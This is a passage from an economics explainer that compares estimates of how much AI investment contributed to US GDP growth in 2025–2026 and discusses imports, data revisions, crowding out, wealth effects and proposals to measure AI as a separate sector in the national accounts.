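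In August, a Wall Street Journal report also put AI's share of US growth at about a third, according to PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth*. The report counted three channels, only one of which was technology companies' spending, so it matches Knightley's estimate partly by coincidence.

In August, Goldman Sachs economists put AI investment at about $600 billion for the year, or 2% of GDP, but still called claims of a very large contribution to growth exaggerated, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026). Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026), published in September, puts the current net contribution at about 0.1 percentage points.

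Menzie Chinn reached a similar result. In *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (Econbrowser, 2026), he found that imports of computers and semiconductors roughly offset investment in information equipment and software, except in the second quarter. His November chart showed the same for the third quarter.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Imports | Result |
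|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | Information processing equipment, software | Not subtracted | 92% of growth |
| J.P. Morgan | First half of 2025 | AI-related capital spending | Apparently not subtracted | 1.1 points |
| Evercore ISI | First half of 2025 | AI-driven investment | Not subtracted | 70% of growth |
| Patro and Rubinton | First nine months of 2025 | Information processing equipment, software, research, data-centre construction | Not subtracted | 0.97 points, or 39% of growth |
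| Carpinelli and colleagues | First nine months of 2025 | Information processing equipment, software | Subtracted | 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points by quarter; 15–20% of growth |
| MRB Partners | 2025 | AI-related investment | Both ways | 0.9 points gross, 0.4–0.5 net |
| Morningstar | 2025 | AI investment, including structures and capitalised AI services | Subtracted | 0.4 points |
| Politano | 2025 | AI investment | Subtracted | 0.2 points |
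| Goldman Sachs (Hatzius) | 2025 | AI investment | Subtracted | About 0 |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Software, computers, data centres, power facilities | Partly subtracted | 0.14 points |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Same | Partly subtracted | 0.73 points, or 35% of growth |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Three definitions | Subtracted in the narrowest | 50%, 44% and 36% of growth |
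| Goldman Sachs | September 2026 | AI investment | Subtracted | 0.1 points |
| Chinn | Third quarter of 2026 | Computers, software | Computers and semiconductors subtracted | About 0 |

### From the highest figure to the lowest

Many of the estimates in the table differ because they cover different periods, so it helps to compare estimates for the same quarter. In their published data, Soto and colleagues split AI's contribution in each quarter into software, data centres, power facilities, computers and net exports. In the first quarter of 2026, computers added 0.59 points, software 0.53, and data centres and power facilities 0.03 each. CEPR (2026), the quarterly GDP commentary of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a think tank, gives similar figures of 0.58 for computers and 0.51 for software.

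The table below starts with everything and changes one choice at a time. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Choice | Contribution | Share of 2.1% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Count all four categories | 1.18 points | 56% |
| Leave out software | 0.65 points | 31% |
| Count only the amount above the 2022–2024 average | 0.56 points | 27% |
| Subtract net computer imports, as Soto and colleagues weight them | 0.12 points | 6% |
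| Subtract all net computer imports | −0.17 points | −8% |

The third row subtracts 0.09 points, the average quarterly contribution of computers, data centres and power facilities from 2022 to 2024. The fourth row likewise counts only the drag from imports above its average. The last row assumes that Soto and colleagues counted about 60% of net computer imports, the illustrative weight used in the earlier discussion of their method. That row probably subtracts too much, because households bought some of those computers.

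Software and imports account for nearly all of the movement. Removing the trend hardly matters, because these three categories together added little to GDP growth before 2025. It would matter more if software were included, since software alone added an average of 0.19 percentage points a quarter from 2022 to 2024. The baseline also includes two years in which companies were already buying GPUs, so subtracting it removes some AI spending as well as ordinary spending.

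An above-trend estimate can also measure the accumulated effect on the size of the economy rather than annual growth. S&P Global estimated that US GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about 0.5% larger than it would have been if data-centre and power construction, information processing equipment, software and research had grown in line with their 2011–2022 trend. Spread over the two and a half years since the end of 2022, this difference comes to about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year.

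### Why the 2025 estimates disagree

The same choices can reproduce most of the published net figures for 2025. The table averages the four quarterly contributions from Soto and colleagues, again assuming their weight is about 60%.

| What counts | Average contribution in 2025 | Published estimates of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| All four categories, no imports subtracted | 0.80 points | MRB Partners (0.9) |
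| All four, imports partly subtracted | 0.52 points | MRB Partners (0.4–0.5) |
| All four, all net computer imports subtracted | 0.33 points | Morningstar (0.4) |
| No software, imports partly subtracted | 0.21 points | Politano (0.2) |
| No software, all net computer imports subtracted | 0.03 points | Goldman Sachs (about 0) |

The table shows that ordinary data can produce an estimate of either zero or half a percentage point, though similar estimates may come from different methods. Counting only hardware and buildings, and subtracting all imported computers, gives an estimate close to zero. Adding software raises it by 0.3 percentage points.

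Morningstar objects that Goldman Sachs's zero estimate leaves out the parts of data centres other than computing equipment, as well as AI services that the accounts record as investment in software and other intangible assets. The treatment of software matters much more than the omission of buildings and power, which data from Soto and colleagues suggest added only about 0.05 points a quarter in total in 2025.

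It is unclear whether software belongs in the total. Software added an average of 0.32 points a quarter to growth in 2022, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of that year. The average fell to 0.12 points in 2023 and 2024, then recovered to 0.31 in 2025. Since software added no more to growth in 2025 than before the AI boom, it is doubtful that AI accounted for the whole amount. But AI's part could have grown while the rest shrank, and Axios reports that companies facing large AI bills may be cutting other software spending. The case for including computers is much clearer, because they subtracted slightly from growth in 2022 but added an average of 0.45 points a quarter in 2025.

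### When growth is small

AI's share of growth depends on growth in the rest of the economy as well as on AI's own contribution. If AI investment adds half a percentage point to GDP growth, its share is a sixth when GDP grows by 3%, half when GDP grows by 1%, and five times total growth when GDP grows by 0.1%. If GDP shrinks by 1%, the share is −50%, which could be misread as AI worsening the decline when it made the decline smaller.

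The two most recent quarters in Soto and colleagues' data show how misleading this can be. The growth rate for the fourth quarter of 2025 comes from the chart in Brown's report on the latest GDP release.

| | Fourth quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| AI, gross | 0.75 points (375%) | 1.18 points (56%) |
| AI, net | 0.14 points (70%) | 0.73 points (35%) |
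| Everything else, net | 0.06 points | 1.37 points |

AI's net contribution was five times as large in the first quarter of 2026, but its share of growth halved because the rest of the economy recovered. The 70% share is itself very uncertain because it is based on a growth figure rounded to 0.2%. Actual growth could have been anywhere from 0.15% to 0.25%, which would put the share between 93% and 56%.

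BEA's first estimate for the same quarter gave a different result. Levine's *AI Investment Shines in a Sluggish Economy* reported that growth was 1.4% and that AI investment accounted for slightly more than all of it. Levine wrote that AI would still have represented nearly 60% of growth without the federal government shutdown. Together, these shares imply growth of about 2.4% without the shutdown. The shutdown thus raised AI's share from under 60% to over 100% by lowering total growth.

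Averaging over more quarters makes the share more stable. From the start of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, Soto and colleagues' estimates average 0.87 percentage points for the gross contribution and 0.56 for the net contribution. GDP growth averaged about 2.1%, so the shares are about 41% and 26%. The newsletter Platypus Economics found that more than three-fifths of growth over five quarters came from AI-related spending, which implies that it used either wider categories or a different period.

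For most purposes, percentage points are less likely to mislead than shares of growth. Readers can directly compare estimates of 0.14 points for one quarter and 0.73 for the next, and neither figure changes when growth in the rest of the economy does.

### Revisions

BEA revises GDP several times, so a share of growth calculated from one release can be badly out of date a year later. The table divides three published estimates of AI's contribution by earlier and later estimates of growth for the same period.

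| Period | AI contribution | Earlier growth estimate | Share | Latest growth estimate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 0.3 points net (Carpinelli and colleagues) | −0.6% | −50% | 0.1% | 300% |
| First half of 2025 | 1.5 points gross (Furman) | 1.6% | 92% | 2.05% | 72% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.14 points net (Soto and colleagues) | 1.4% | 10% | 0.2% | 70% |

The table holds AI's contribution fixed to show how changes in the growth rate alone affect its share. BEA also revises investment and imports, so a recalculated share should use a contribution and a growth rate from the same release. The 70% share for the fourth quarter of 2025 does not, because its contribution comes from data available in July 2026 and its growth rate from November.

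Rainey reported that GDP grew by 3.4% in the advance estimate for the third quarter of 2026, with computers up 37.4% and software up 9.6%. Computers are about 1.3% of GDP. Software is about 2.3%, based on CEPR's figures for the first quarter, when software grew by 22.6% and added 0.51 points to GDP growth. Together, computers and software therefore made a gross contribution of about 0.7 points, or a fifth of growth.

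Four weeks later, BEA raised growth to 4.3%. It revised growth in business investment from 12.7% to 16.1%. Since business investment is roughly 14% of GDP, this accounts for nearly half a point of the 0.9-point revision. Much of the change in investment was in software. If all of it was, the gross contribution of computers and software rose to about 1.2 points, or 27% of the new growth rate. Part of that increase reflects new price data rather than extra spending.

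The net figure changed much less. Chinn's comparison of the two releases shows that BEA revised up combined real imports of computers and semiconductors, although it revised down semiconductor imports alone. After the revision, AI-related investment and AI-related imports still roughly cancelled each other out.

The import figure and the gross contribution need to cover the same products. Subtracting the 1.5 points that Kommersant reported for imports of AI equipment from the gross contribution of 1.2 points would give −0.3 points, but this would mean little because only the import figure includes telecommunications equipment.

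### Gross or net?

BEA reports every kind of spending gross, without subtracting imports, so consumer spending's contribution to growth includes foreign clothes, cars and phones. Economists who subtract imports from AI investment but not from consumer spending therefore understate AI's relative contribution. When Carpinelli and colleagues write that consumers remained the main source of growth, they compare technology's net contribution with consumer spending's gross contribution. A consistent comparison would use either gross or net figures for both.

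The gross figure is also easier to calculate because it needs only investment data, while a net figure requires deciding which imports went into data centres and in which quarter companies installed them. The gross figure measures how much AI added to spending by American buyers, which helps a central bank judge whether demand is growing too fast.

But a gross figure is misleading as a share of GDP growth. Suppose AI investment adds 1 point, all other spending adds 2 points and imports subtract 1 point, so that GDP grows by 2%. AI then accounts for 50% of growth, other spending for 100% and imports for −50%. Readers told that AI was half of growth will assume that everything else was the other half. It is more sensible to divide a gross figure by the growth in spending, which is 3 points here, making AI's share a third. Furman's 92% would also be lower as a share of spending growth if imports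 rose over the same months.

Net figures suit GDP better because US GDP counts only production in the United States. If economists subtract the right imports from every category, the contributions add up to total growth, and no category includes work done in Taiwan or Mexico. The net figure measures how much of the increase in American production came from building and equipping data centres and writing software. Hatzius made this point when he said that much of the spending adds to the GDP of Taiwan and Korea.

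The official net figure substantially understates AI's contribution, however, because BEA's trade data leave out most of Nvidia's profit on chips it sells abroad. Epoch AI estimates that the missing profit amounts to 0.3 percentage points of growth over the past year, as much as AI's whole contribution in some published estimates. That is also close to the gap between Goldman's official and "true" figures, and to the 0.2 points that Morningstar thinks BEA misses. Correcting the accounts would raise both total growth and AI's part of it. If growth were 2% and AI's net contribution zero, adding 0.3 points to both would make AI's share 13%.

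For a claim about GDP growth, the net figure is better, in percentage points and over at least a year. For 2025, that figure is between zero and about half a point as officially measured, depending mostly on how much software investment is due to AI. It would be perhaps 0.3 points higher if the accounts included Nvidia's profit.

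## Accounting contribution and causal effect

Investment in computers, software and data centres contributed 0.7 percentage points to US growth of 2.2% in 2025, according to *With the rise of generative artificial intelligence, digital investment is contributing more* (2026), a note by INSEE, the French statistical office. This does not establish that the economy would have grown by only 1.5% without AI. In *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, an article on the IMF's website, Estevao (2026) infers from AI's large share of growth that GDP "would have been markedly weaker" without it.

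An accounting contribution divides up the growth that happened, but doesn't show how much of it AI caused. To find that, economists need a counterfactual, an estimate of how the economy would have grown if the AI boom had not happened and everything else had been the same. Suppose a company spends $100 on a data centre, of which $75 pays for imported equipment and $25 for American builders. The net contribution is $25 regardless of what the builders would have done otherwise, but the effect on GDP depends on it.

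| What the builders would have done otherwise | Net contribution | Other building lost | Extra spending out of builders' pay | Effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, for lack of work | $25 | $0 | $10 | +$35 |
| Built a $25 warehouse | $25 | −$25 | $0 | $0 |

Furman made this point about his own figure of 92%. Fortune reported his view that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have brought more growth in other sectors, perhaps enough to make up for half of the lost growth.

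### Simulating the economy without the boom

A year later, Furman (2026) tried to calculate the effect in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, using FRB/US, a 284-equation model that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasting since 1996. He first had the model reproduce what happened in each quarter, then changed one input and solved it again. The input was the amount by which spending on computers, communication equipment and data-centre construction exceeded its 2015–2022 trend. This excess reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, and he assumed that 75% of it went on imports.

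In the simulation, the buildout alone raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. The American part of the spending was a quarter of 1.3%, or 0.33% of GDP, so the effect roughly equals the net spending. In the model, extra spending out of new incomes must therefore roughly offset the investment lost to higher interest rates. Spread over the period since the boom began in mid-2024, 0.3% comes to just over 0.1 percentage points of growth a year, in line with Goldman Sachs's net accounting estimate.

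Furman warns in *What If?* that FRB/US tends to give small responses, partly because its estimates come from calmer times, and that it models supply chains and the financial system poorly. His import share also counts Nvidia's profit on imported servers as foreign, so the boom probably raised American production by more than official GDP shows. The simulation also leaves out any productivity gain, which the Congressional Budget Office expects to be only about 0.1 percentage points a year, according to a Reuters report by Lawder and Cowan.

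### Is AI crowding out other investment?

Other kinds of investment have been weak. Knightley finds that business investment outside computers and software fell year on year for six straight quarters, from late 2024 to early 2026, and thinks technology spending "cannibalised" it. Housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and Rainey blamed data centres for that too. Furman calculates that private investment other than computers, communication equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

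Krugman (2026), in *AI Versus Everything Else*, argues that AI is reducing other investment. When the economy is near full employment, extra borrowing for data centres raises interest rates, and other companies and home buyers cut back. AI companies do not, because chips lose value so fast that interest is a small part of their cost. For example, a chip that lasts four years loses 25% of its value a year, so a rise in interest rates from 5% to 6% raises its yearly cost from 30% of its price to 31%, or by about 3%. A building that lasts 50 years loses 2% a year, so the same rise takes its yearly cost from 7% to 8%, or by about 14%. This argument fits the charts in Econbrowser's *Interest Sensitive and Insensitive Investment and the Two Speed Economy* (2026), where AI-related investment keeps growing despite high interest rates, while other business investment is below its recent peak.

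They also fit other explanations:

- **Interest rates.** Rates were high before the boom. INSEE notes that the Federal Reserve was already keeping them high in 2023 and 2024, when investment in computers and software was flat. Knightley attributes weak home building to mortgage rates and to the rise in house prices after the pandemic.
- **Tariffs.** In Furman's simulations, the AI boom, including its effect on share prices, raised the Federal Reserve's policy rate by about 0.35 percentage points, and the tariffs of 2025 and 2026 raised it by about 0.4. Tariffs therefore did as much as AI to make borrowing expensive.
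- **The end of subsidies.** Factories led the fall in construction, with a drop of 22% over the past year after adjusting for costs. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had provided $52.7 billion for chip manufacturing and research, and Knightley links the fall in technology construction outside data centres to the end of that programme. Companies would have stopped building these factories without AI.

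The timing also suggests that AI companies' borrowing was not the main cause of the fall in other business investment. According to the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, AI companies paid for their investment almost entirely out of their own earnings until late 2025, when they began to raise more than $100 billion of new debt. Other business investment had been falling for about a year by then. Goldman Sachs economists estimate that AI borrowing has raised other companies' borrowing costs by 0.05 percentage points and cut their investment by perhaps $10 billion (Axios). The fall in other business investment from 16.8% to 16.1% of GDP is worth about $225 billion a year.

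Competition for builders is easier to see. The Goldman economists found that profit margins on data-centre construction are more than twice those on non-technology projects, which draws workers and machinery away from other sites. But data-centre construction rose by only about $51 billion over the year to October 2026, while other nonresidential building, excluding power stations, fell by 13%, which is probably at least $75 billion. A shortage of builders also can't explain why companies bought less of other equipment, such as trucks and machinery. Those purchases fell at an annual rate of 17% in the last quarter of 2025 (Edwards 2026, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*).

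AI also uses electricity and memory chips that other industries need. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, concludes that price increases for data-centre inputs and software have been large enough to raise headline inflation. If a car maker builds fewer cars because memory is expensive, GDP falls, but the loss is recorded as lower car output and no estimate of AI's contribution includes it.

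Krugman's best evidence is a comparison with the 1990s, when investment outside technology rose during the technology boom. He attributes the difference to America's heavy foreign borrowing in that decade. A country's investment equals its own saving plus its net borrowing from abroad, which matches its trade deficit. This time, Furman finds, the overall trade balance has hardly changed, because the non-AI deficit shrank as the AI deficit grew. The rise in AI investment therefore had to be matched by more American saving or less investment in other things. But the figures would be the same if investment in factories and housing had fallen for unrelated reasons, freeing savings for data centres.

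AI has probably caused some of the decline in other investment, but the declines in factory and housing investment have other clear causes. Competition for credit may matter more from now on. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) expects five large technology companies to spend more than $800 billion on capital projects in 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

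### Building work and imported servers

The boom also creates income that people then spend. Economists call the total change in GDP per dollar of initial spending a multiplier. If people spend 40 cents of each extra dollar of income on American products, the multiplier is 1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …, or about 1.7.

Chinn points out on Econbrowser that the multiplier for building data centres and power stations should differ from the one for imported equipment. Buying an imported server creates no income for American factory workers, so there is little income to spend again. It also displaces little American production, because few American factories make a substitute. In the earlier example of a $4.4 million investment per rack, about $1.09 million paid for American production. With a multiplier of 1.7, that adds about $1.9 million to GDP. Applying the multiplier to the whole investment would give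 $7.5 million, overstating the effect about fourfold.

Even the $1.9 million figure depends on workers being available. When they aren't, the Federal Reserve raises interest rates to hold back demand, which is why the multiplier on American production in Furman's simulation is only about 1.

Local studies find larger effects. *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) covers about 770 American data centres and compares the places that got one with a weighted mix of similar places that did not. Private employment rose by 4% to 5% where a data centre opened. This estimate can't be scaled up to the whole country, because some of the workers may have left jobs elsewhere. The comparison also misses the effects of higher interest rates, which affect every county.

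### Share prices and consumer spending

People who own shares spend more when prices rise, which economists call the wealth effect. No estimate based on investment includes it.

*Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?* (Bigot and Espic, 2026) attributes about half of the 2.1% growth in American consumption in 2025 to rising household wealth. The estimate comes from an equation, fitted to quarterly data from 1990 to 2019, that links consumption to income, government transfers, credit, share prices and unemployment, and in which consumption tends to return to a long-run relationship with income and wealth. Consumption is nearly 70% of GDP, so half of its growth contributed about 0.7 percentage points to GDP growth, before subtracting imported consumer goods. The estimate covers all household wealth, not only gains from AI.

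INSEE used the same type of model over the same years and found a much smaller effect, 0.2 percentage points of consumption growth and 0.1 points of GDP growth. The model explains only 1.7 points of the 2.6% rise in consumption that INSEE records for 2025, so it may miss part of the wealth effect. But its link between financial wealth and consumption is only weakly significant, and a fivefold gap between estimates from such similar models means that neither is very reliable.

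Knightley takes a simpler approach. Household financial assets rose by $33 trillion, from $109 trillion to $142 trillion, in the three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. He assumes that households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, which gives about $500 billion in extra spending. Over 14 quarters, that is about $36 billion a quarter, or 0.44% of GDP.

The 1.5 cents is a reasonable guess. Knightley cites Federal Reserve research by Beach, Gamber and Moran (2025), which estimates that the highest-income fifth of households spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth and the rest spend 7.5 cents. An average of 1.5 cents implies that about 90% of the gains went to the highest-income fifth. Oxford Economics' *US Wealth effects are a major swing factor for the consumer outlook* (2026) gives a higher figure of 4 cents for shares.

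Dividing by 14 quarters is a mistake, however. Estimates like these are usually annual rates, as INSEE says of the standard 3-cent figure. Someone who gains $100 spends an extra $1.50 every year the gain lasts, not just once.

| | Households spend 1.5 cents once, over 14 quarters | Households spend 1.5 cents every year |
|---|---|---|
| Extra spending by mid-2026, annual rate | $144 billion | $500 billion |
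| Share of GDP | 0.44% | 1.5% |
| Average addition to annual growth | 0.1 points | 0.4 points |

Knightley's 0.44% is also a level, so it can't be added to the percentages of growth in the rest of his analysis. By coincidence, it is close to the average yearly increase in spending, which is $500 billion divided by three and a half years, or about 0.44% of GDP. That calculation assumes that households adjust at once, but INSEE's model suggests that they take years.

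Only part of this is due to AI. The $33 trillion covers all financial assets, including bank deposits and new savings, although Knightley calls it equity wealth. Furman reports that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American listed companies since ChatGPT's release. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. If the seven had also risen by half, the total gain would have been roughly 30% smaller.

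Applying that 30% to the $33 trillion gives about $10 trillion of AI wealth. At 1.5 to 4 cents per dollar, that wealth would raise annual spending by $150 billion to $400 billion, or 0.5% to 1.2% of GDP, and annual growth by 0.1 to 0.35 percentage points. These figures are probably too high, because some of the spending goes to imports and the Federal Reserve raises interest rates in response.

Furman's simulation allows for the Federal Reserve's response. In it, data centres raise GDP by 0.3%, and the rise in AI share prices adds about as much again, bringing the total effect of the boom to 0.6%. If the boom ended and the share gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after.

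Other estimates of a reversal are larger. Chinn, using Bigot and Espic's result, calculates on Econbrowser that GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower if household wealth stopped rising in 2026. The IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) describes a scenario in which a moderate fall in AI share prices and tighter credit reduce global growth by 0.4%. The American stock market is now worth 226% of GDP, compared with 132% in 2001, so the same percentage fall would destroy 1.7 times as much wealth relative to GDP.

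## Counting AI as a single sector

Published estimates of AI's share of US growth disagree largely because economists define AI differently. A statistical agency could resolve much of this disagreement by adopting one definition and publishing one figure. BEA's method for this is a satellite account, which regroups activity that GDP already includes. Korinek and McKelvey propose an "AI GDP" that departs further from the official accounts by treating AI as a separate economy.

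### How a satellite account works

BEA already has satellite accounts for travel and tourism, outdoor recreation, the marine economy and the digital economy. They follow the definitions of the main accounts, so BEA can express each area as a share of GDP. In 2022 the marine economy was 1.8% of GDP and the digital economy was 10.0%. These areas can overlap, so their shares can't always be added. For example, an AI account and the digital economy account would both include AI software, and adding their shares would count it twice.

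Highfill and colleagues describe three steps for building such an account:

1. BEA picks the relevant products from its supply and use tables, which list thousands of products along with the industries that make them and the buyers that use them.
2. Where a product category is too broad, BEA estimates how much of it belongs to the theme.
3. BEA uses the tables to trace which industries made that part, and calculates their value added, employment and pay.

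Suppose BEA picks three products for an AI account. All the numbers below are invented.

| Product | US output | AI share | AI output | Value added per $1 of output | AI value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | $200 | 10% | $20 | $0.70 | $14 |
| Computing services | $100 | 30% | $30 | $0.50 | $15 |
| Research | $100 | 20% | $20 | $0.60 | $12 |
| Total | $400 | | $70 | | $41 |

The contribution to GDP is $41, not $70, because the $70 includes what the producers bought from suppliers. The AI shares affect the result most. For example, if 20% of software were AI, the total would be $55.

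The fifth column can also mislead. If BEA applied the software industry's average to AI companies, it would probably overstate their value added, because they spend much more on rented computing than ordinary software companies do. If AI companies kept only 40 cents of each dollar, AI software would add $8 instead of $14.

### Where to draw the boundary

The AI shares depend on what counts as AI, and American agencies define it broadly. The Census Bureau's definition includes speech recognition, machine vision and data analytics, so a bank's ten-year-old fraud detection program could qualify. Small changes in survey wording also have large effects. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking businesses whether they used AI to produce goods and services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. The share answering yes rose from 10% to 17%, according to Goldschlag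 (2026) in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a report for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank.

Even with an agreed definition, BEA has to decide how much of the supply chain to count. Highfill and colleagues suggest starting with chip manufacturing, software, computer and data services, and research. They leave open whether data-centre construction should be included.

There are reasonable arguments for and against including data centre construction in the AI sector. Companies would not be building most of these data centres without the demand for AI. But AI companies use data centres as a car maker uses its factory, and statisticians don't count building a car factory as car production. Including construction would add as much as 0.3% of GDP at the October 2026 rate, and BEA would still have to separate AI data centres from those that host websites.

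The electricity a data centre buys is an input to AI, so an account that follows the whole supply chain would include the power company's value added. Building a new power station is harder to assign, because the station may also supply homes and factories for decades.

For growth, neither decision matters nearly as much as how to count software, which added far more in early 2026 than data centres and power facilities combined. Companies invest more than $700 billion a year in software, and most of it has no obvious connection with AI. But some of it should count, since companies making AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output, according to Carollo and colleagues. BEA would also have to split individual products, such as a $13 subscription that combines a $3 AI assistant with $10 of ordinary software.

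### The data that BEA could use

Highfill and colleagues go through the possible sources and conclude that all of them have significant faults.

| Activity | Possible source | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Trade data from the Census Bureau and the International Trade Administration | Categories mix AI chips with others |
| Chips | AI infrastructure data sold by the research firm IDC | May cost more than BEA can afford |
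| Chips, software and services | Company filings | Detail varies from year to year and may not separate US from foreign production |
| Software and services | Official data on jobs and pay by occupation | Occupations include people who do no AI work |
| Company research | National Science Foundation surveys | No consistent AI questions since 2019 |
| University research | Education surveys | Would need new questions |
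| Government research | Agency budgets | Hard to combine, so some spending may be missed |
| Prices | Private price data | No official price index for AI products |

Company filings would cover most of the AI chip market because a few companies dominate it. But Nvidia's revenue includes what it pays TSMC to make the chips in Taiwan, and much of that revenue comes from foreign customers. BEA would need to remove the foreign manufacturing and keep the American design work, which its export data appear to miss.

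The occupation data, by contrast, cover the right country but include work unrelated to AI. Highfill and colleagues mention data scientists, database architects and software testers as AI-related occupations, but many of these people worked on other things long before the AI boom and still do. Highfill and colleagues suggest using these workers' pay as a ceiling for estimates. AI's contribution could exceed it, because AI companies also employ research scientists and sell much more than the value of their employees' time.

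Broader indicators could serve as a check. In a 2019 Census Bureau survey, about 0.5% of private companies said they had sold AI technologies between 2016 and 2018. The share of American patent applications involving AI rose from 9% in 2002 to nearly 16% in 2018. Neither figure measures production, and both predate the boom.

Goldschlag reports that the 2025 round of the Census Bureau's Annual Integrated Economic Survey was due to ask companies in many industries how much they spend on AI. The answers would help determine how much of AI companies' output goes to American businesses as an intermediate input, which existing data cannot settle. Some companies will understate their spending because they don't know which of their software contains AI or what part of the price it accounts for. The results will also be slow to arrive, and in mid-2026 the latest data available from the survey were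 for 2023.

### Plans at BEA and elsewhere

BEA intends to publish a figure before it has ideal data. In June 2026 its director promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy "this year" (Arora 2026). He said BEA had made progress in estimating production through data-centre construction, the development of algorithms, energy use and other activities. This suggests that BEA will define the AI economy more broadly than the four areas Highfill and colleagues started with.

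BEA does not appear to have published the statistics by early December. BEA's *Release Schedule* lists nothing on AI for the rest of 2026, although experimental figures could come out separately.

A one-off estimate would be much easier to produce than a regular account. Highfill and colleagues say that a new satellite account often takes years, and that BEA usually needs money from Congress or another agency for the staff and private data. Adding AI questions to government surveys would take "many years". Regular updates are not guaranteed even after an account exists. The latest digital economy estimates listed on BEA's *Digital Economy* page came out in December 2023 and end with 2022.

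Brookings wants the government to start with a faster measure, a Generative AI Intensity Index. AI providers already count the tokens their models process. They would convert these counts, along with images and other output, into a common unit and report totals by industry and region, without identifying customers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write the counting rules, and a task force of several agencies would oversee the work.

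An index built from token counts would show where companies use AI weeks or months before any survey, but it would not measure production. If a new model writes answers twice as long, the index doubles even if the answers are no more useful to customers. The index could also fall when providers find ways to do the same job with fewer tokens.

In the longer term, Brookings wants BEA to show AI equipment and research separately within investment, and to add an AI services category to the industry accounts. It also proposes tables that trace AI inputs across borders, and measures of the household work that AI saves. BEA could make the first two changes within a satellite account.

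Brookings also wants an ideal account to subtract costs such as data breaches and the income lost by writers and artists whose work AI companies used for training. Subtracting these costs would make AI hard to compare with other industries. GDP includes car production without deducting the harm from car accidents, so AI would look smaller than a car industry of the same size.

The OECD has begun to estimate AI investment in the European Union. It did not use public announcements because they mix actual spending, soft commitments and political plans covering several years, according to *Measuring AI investment*, a page on its AI website. A related working paper, *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, instead multiplies categories from the national accounts by AI shares drawn from patents, university programmes and workforce statistics.

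This resembles BEA's second step and has the same weakness, because a country's share of AI patents may differ greatly from AI's share of its spending. The OECD estimates also cover corporate training and specialists' pay. The national accounts treat training as a current cost and already include some specialists' pay in the value of in-house software and research. The totals therefore cannot be treated as part of official investment.

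The new AI item in the 2025 SNA will eventually make countries' figures easier to compare, but it is a category within software, so it covers only part of what a satellite account would include.

If BEA produced an account, it would show which industries make AI and how many people they employ, which the current tables do not. It would also give AI a share of GDP that economists could compare with other sectors. BEA would have to publish the share of software it counts as AI, the assumption behind most of the disagreement over 2025. The account would probably not recover Nvidia's missing profit, because it would use the same trade data as GDP.

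### An island of computing

Korinek and McKelvey ask readers to imagine that all AI data centres and research laboratories are on an island, while people, power stations and chip factories are on the mainland. The island buys chips, electricity and labour from the mainland and sells it AI services. The island also trains models, which it keeps and uses to provide services later.

The island's GDP is everything it produces for sale or investment, minus what it imports. Korinek and McKelvey call this AI GDP. The table below shows their 2025 estimate in billions of dollars.

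| Item | Amount | How they estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Training and other research | +109.6 | Half of all AI computing |
| AI services | +164.4 | The other half, multiplied by 1.5 |
| Electricity | −11.9 | Power use at industrial prices |
| Labour for AI services | −11.0 | 10% of the computing used for inference |
| Data-centre labour | −0.4 | A fixed number of staff for a given amount of rack space |
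| AI GDP | 250.7 | |

The total was $41.9 billion in 2023 and $102.5 billion in 2024, and it grew by about 145% in both 2024 and 2025. Korinek and McKelvey compare the 2025 figure with the revenue of American passenger airlines. The comparison understates AI's relative size because airline revenue includes the cost of fuel and aircraft maintenance, while AI GDP excludes purchased inputs.

Companies do not report most of these amounts, so the computing figures are estimated in the same way as the earlier training costs, by converting electricity use into chip hours and multiplying by rents. The conversion depends on how much power each type of chip uses and on its share of the installed stock. For example, if data centres used 1 million kilowatt-hours and running one chip for an hour took 1 kilowatt-hour, including cooling, the chips ran for 1 million hours. At a rent of $2 an hour, the computing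 was worth $2 million.

The 2025 figure is based on 2024 projections of data centres' power use rather than measured use. Korinek and McKelvey also take the lowest contract rent for each chip, which may understate the total.

When the method was checked against data on worldwide chip sales, the two agreed after adjusting for the difference in coverage, but the growth rates fit less well. The sales data imply that worldwide spending grew by 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025, or about tenfold over the two years, while the US estimate grew about sixfold. Both can be right only if the US share of the world's AI computing fell by more than 40% in two years, for example from 88% to 50%.

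The estimate also depends on the assumed even split between research and inference and on the 1.5 multiplier, which is based on limited data on AI companies' gross margins. The table shows AI GDP for 2025 in billions of dollars, recalculated with other values.

| Share of computing used for research | Services worth 1.2 times their computing | 1.5 times | 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 222 | 268 | 345 |
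| 50% | 218 | 251 | 306 |
| 70% | 213 | 233 | 266 |

The gross margin matters more than the split. Multipliers of 1.2 and 2 correspond to gross margins of 17% and 50%, respectively.

### Why AI GDP is not a share of GDP

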